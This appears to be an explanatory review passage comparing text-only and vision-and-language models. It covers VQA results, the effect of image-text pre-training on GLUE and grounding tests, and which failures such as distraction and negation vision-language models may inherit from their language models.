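In *A Picture May Be Worth a Hundred Words for Visual Question Answering*, Hirota, Chu and colleagues (2021) removed the detector and gave the large version of RoBERTa the question and a written description of the photograph. The description combined five captions with a longer account spoken by someone looking at the picture, about 95 words and word pieces in all. They compared the results with their own run of LXMERT.

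| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa with a description | 69.7% | 43.6% |
| LXMERT with region features | 65.3% | 41.3% |

RoBERTa's largest lead on VQA v2 is on number questions, where it scores 56.5% against 46.2%. In one example, the description mentions "six snowboards" but the detector misses some of them. In another, a man is pointing at pots, and LXMERT answers that he is cooking, perhaps because the detector found cooking tools. RoBERTa also makes mistakes when the descriptions are good. For example, it fails to give the name on an aeroplane even though the description includes "AirFrance".

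RoBERTa and LXMERT were both right or both wrong on 80% of questions. Only RoBERTa was right on 12%, and only LXMERT on 8%. If two models each answered 75% correctly and their errors were unrelated, they would be both right or both wrong on 62.5%. Many of the errors therefore probably have a shared cause, such as a hard question or a bias in the training data.

RoBERTa, which reads accurate descriptions instead of region features, scores 26 points lower on VQA-CP v2 than on VQA v2. LXMERT's score drops by 24 points. Region features therefore can't be the main reason for LXMERT's poor result when the answer distribution shifts.

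The experiment doesn't show that text is generally a better input than region features. Hirota and colleagues call the comparison unfair because people who could see the photographs wrote the descriptions, and probably mentioned the same things that other people asked about. The description model also scored 40.3% on VQA-CP v2, a point below LXMERT, when it used the base version of BERT instead of RoBERTa. An automatic captioner would introduce further errors, which may be why the caption-based PNP was so fragile under image corruption.

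### Training on images and language skill

Many vision-and-language transformers start with BERT's weights, so image-text pre-training could improve or damage the language ability they inherit from BERT. Iki and Aizawa (2021), in *Effect of Visual Extensions on Natural Language Understanding in Vision-and-Language Models*, tested this on GLUE, a collection of nine text-only tasks that include sentiment, inference and grammar. They used five models that Bugliarello and colleagues had initialized from BERT and trained under equal conditions. Because the models require an image as input, they paired every text with a black image.

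BERT's average score was 77.3. The table shows the scores of models with the new structure before and after image-text pre-training.

| Model | New structure only | After image-text pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| VisualBERT | 77.4 | 72.5 |
| UNITER | 77.9 | 71.4 |
| VL-BERT | 39.5 | 72.4 |
| ViLBERT | 75.6 | 70.9 |
| LXMERT | 78.4 | 70.5 |

For four of the five models, the new structure has little effect, and pre-training causes most or all of the loss. The exception is VL-BERT, which adds an image vector to every word. This may disrupt its language knowledge until it has had further training. The two-stream design doesn't protect language skill either, although it was used in ViLBERT partly for that purpose. The losses are especially large on judging grammar, where BERT scores 54.6 and both VisualBERT and LXMERT score about 39.

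This design can't separate the effect of images from that of captions, which are short and repetitive compared with BERT's original training text. *Does Vision-and-Language Pretraining Improve Lexical Grounding?* (Yun, Sun and Pavlick, 2021) separates them by training a text-only version of VisualBERT on the same captions. One test requires physical common sense, such as choosing between steel wool and a cotton ball to remove the gloss from furniture. The others measure whether a small classifier can recover information about a sentence from the model's vectors.

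| Test | BERT | Captions only | Captions and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical common sense, frozen model | 55.4 | 54.8 | 55.8 |
| Physical common sense, last layer fine-tuned | 60.1 | 58.6 | 61.7 |
| Who does what to whom | 90.1 | 89.0 | 89.6 |
| Which words refer to the same thing | 95.9 | 94.9 | 95.1 |
| Relations between things | 76.3 | 74.4 | 74.8 |

Training on captions alone lowers every score. Adding images recovers part of the loss on sentence structure and gains 1 to 3 points on physical common sense. Yun and colleagues consider these gains too small to show that images improve language skill in general. The results suggest that much of the loss in Iki and Aizawa's study came from the captions, although the two studies used different captions and tests.

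The results in *How to Adapt Pre-trained Vision-and-Language Models to a Text-only Input?* (Hagström and Johansson, 2022) show no sign that images taught LXMERT or VisualBERT more about visual properties than text can. The researchers asked models to complete sentences such as "a mug has a …". They tried seven ways of running the models without a real picture, including an average image, a black image and no image, and took the best score for each model. LXMERT scored 42.8 and VisualBERT 38.1, while BERT scored 49.1 after further training on LXMERT's text. The ranking is uncertain because the scores varied a lot with the wording of the sentence, with standard deviations of 9 to 13 points for these models.

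Hagström and Johansson tested the published LXMERT, which was not initialized from BERT and scored only 15.9 on the grammar task. That may help explain why LXMERT can still answer most questions when their words are shuffled.

### What current models inherit

Most current vision-language models use a large language model to generate their answers, so findings about text-only models now apply to that component. A vision-language model may inherit a weakness from its language model, but a similar failure in both does not prove that it did.

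Susceptibility to distraction is the strongest evidence that vision-and-language models inherit weaknesses from text-only models. Gururangan and colleagues cite 2017 work in which simple misleading sentences, added to a passage, greatly reduced the accuracy of text-only question-answering models. In a similar visual test by Sun and colleagues, irrelevant additions to a picture hurt reasoning models more than the models they were built from. The extra training in reasoning left tolerance of blur and noise about the same, so the problem probably lies mainly in the reasoning rather than the visual encoder.

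The evidence that vision-language models inherit weaknesses from text-only models is weaker for negation. RoBERTa had trouble with negation in text, and the vision-language models tested in *NegVQA* (2025) had trouble with it in questions about images. The language model has to interpret the "not" in such a question, so inheritance is plausible, but the two tests are too different to trace the second failure to the first.

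It's even less clear where errors about familiar objects come from. A current model that is shown a three-legged parrot and answers that it has two legs may have learned the usual number from text, from captioned pictures, or from both. The results of Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that the picture triggers the wrong answer, but the model could still have learned the usual number from text.

Other weaknesses clearly start on the visual side, such as LLaVA's errors when Cui and colleagues attacked only its image encoder.

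The method of Hirota and colleagues could help separate these causes. A tester could take a picture that the full model gets wrong, give the underlying language model an accurate description of it, such as "a parrot standing on three legs", and ask the same question. If the language model answers "two", it has failed to use the description, and the full model may have inherited the error. If it answers "three", the error more likely comes from the visual encoder, the connection between the encoder and the language model, or the training that joined them.
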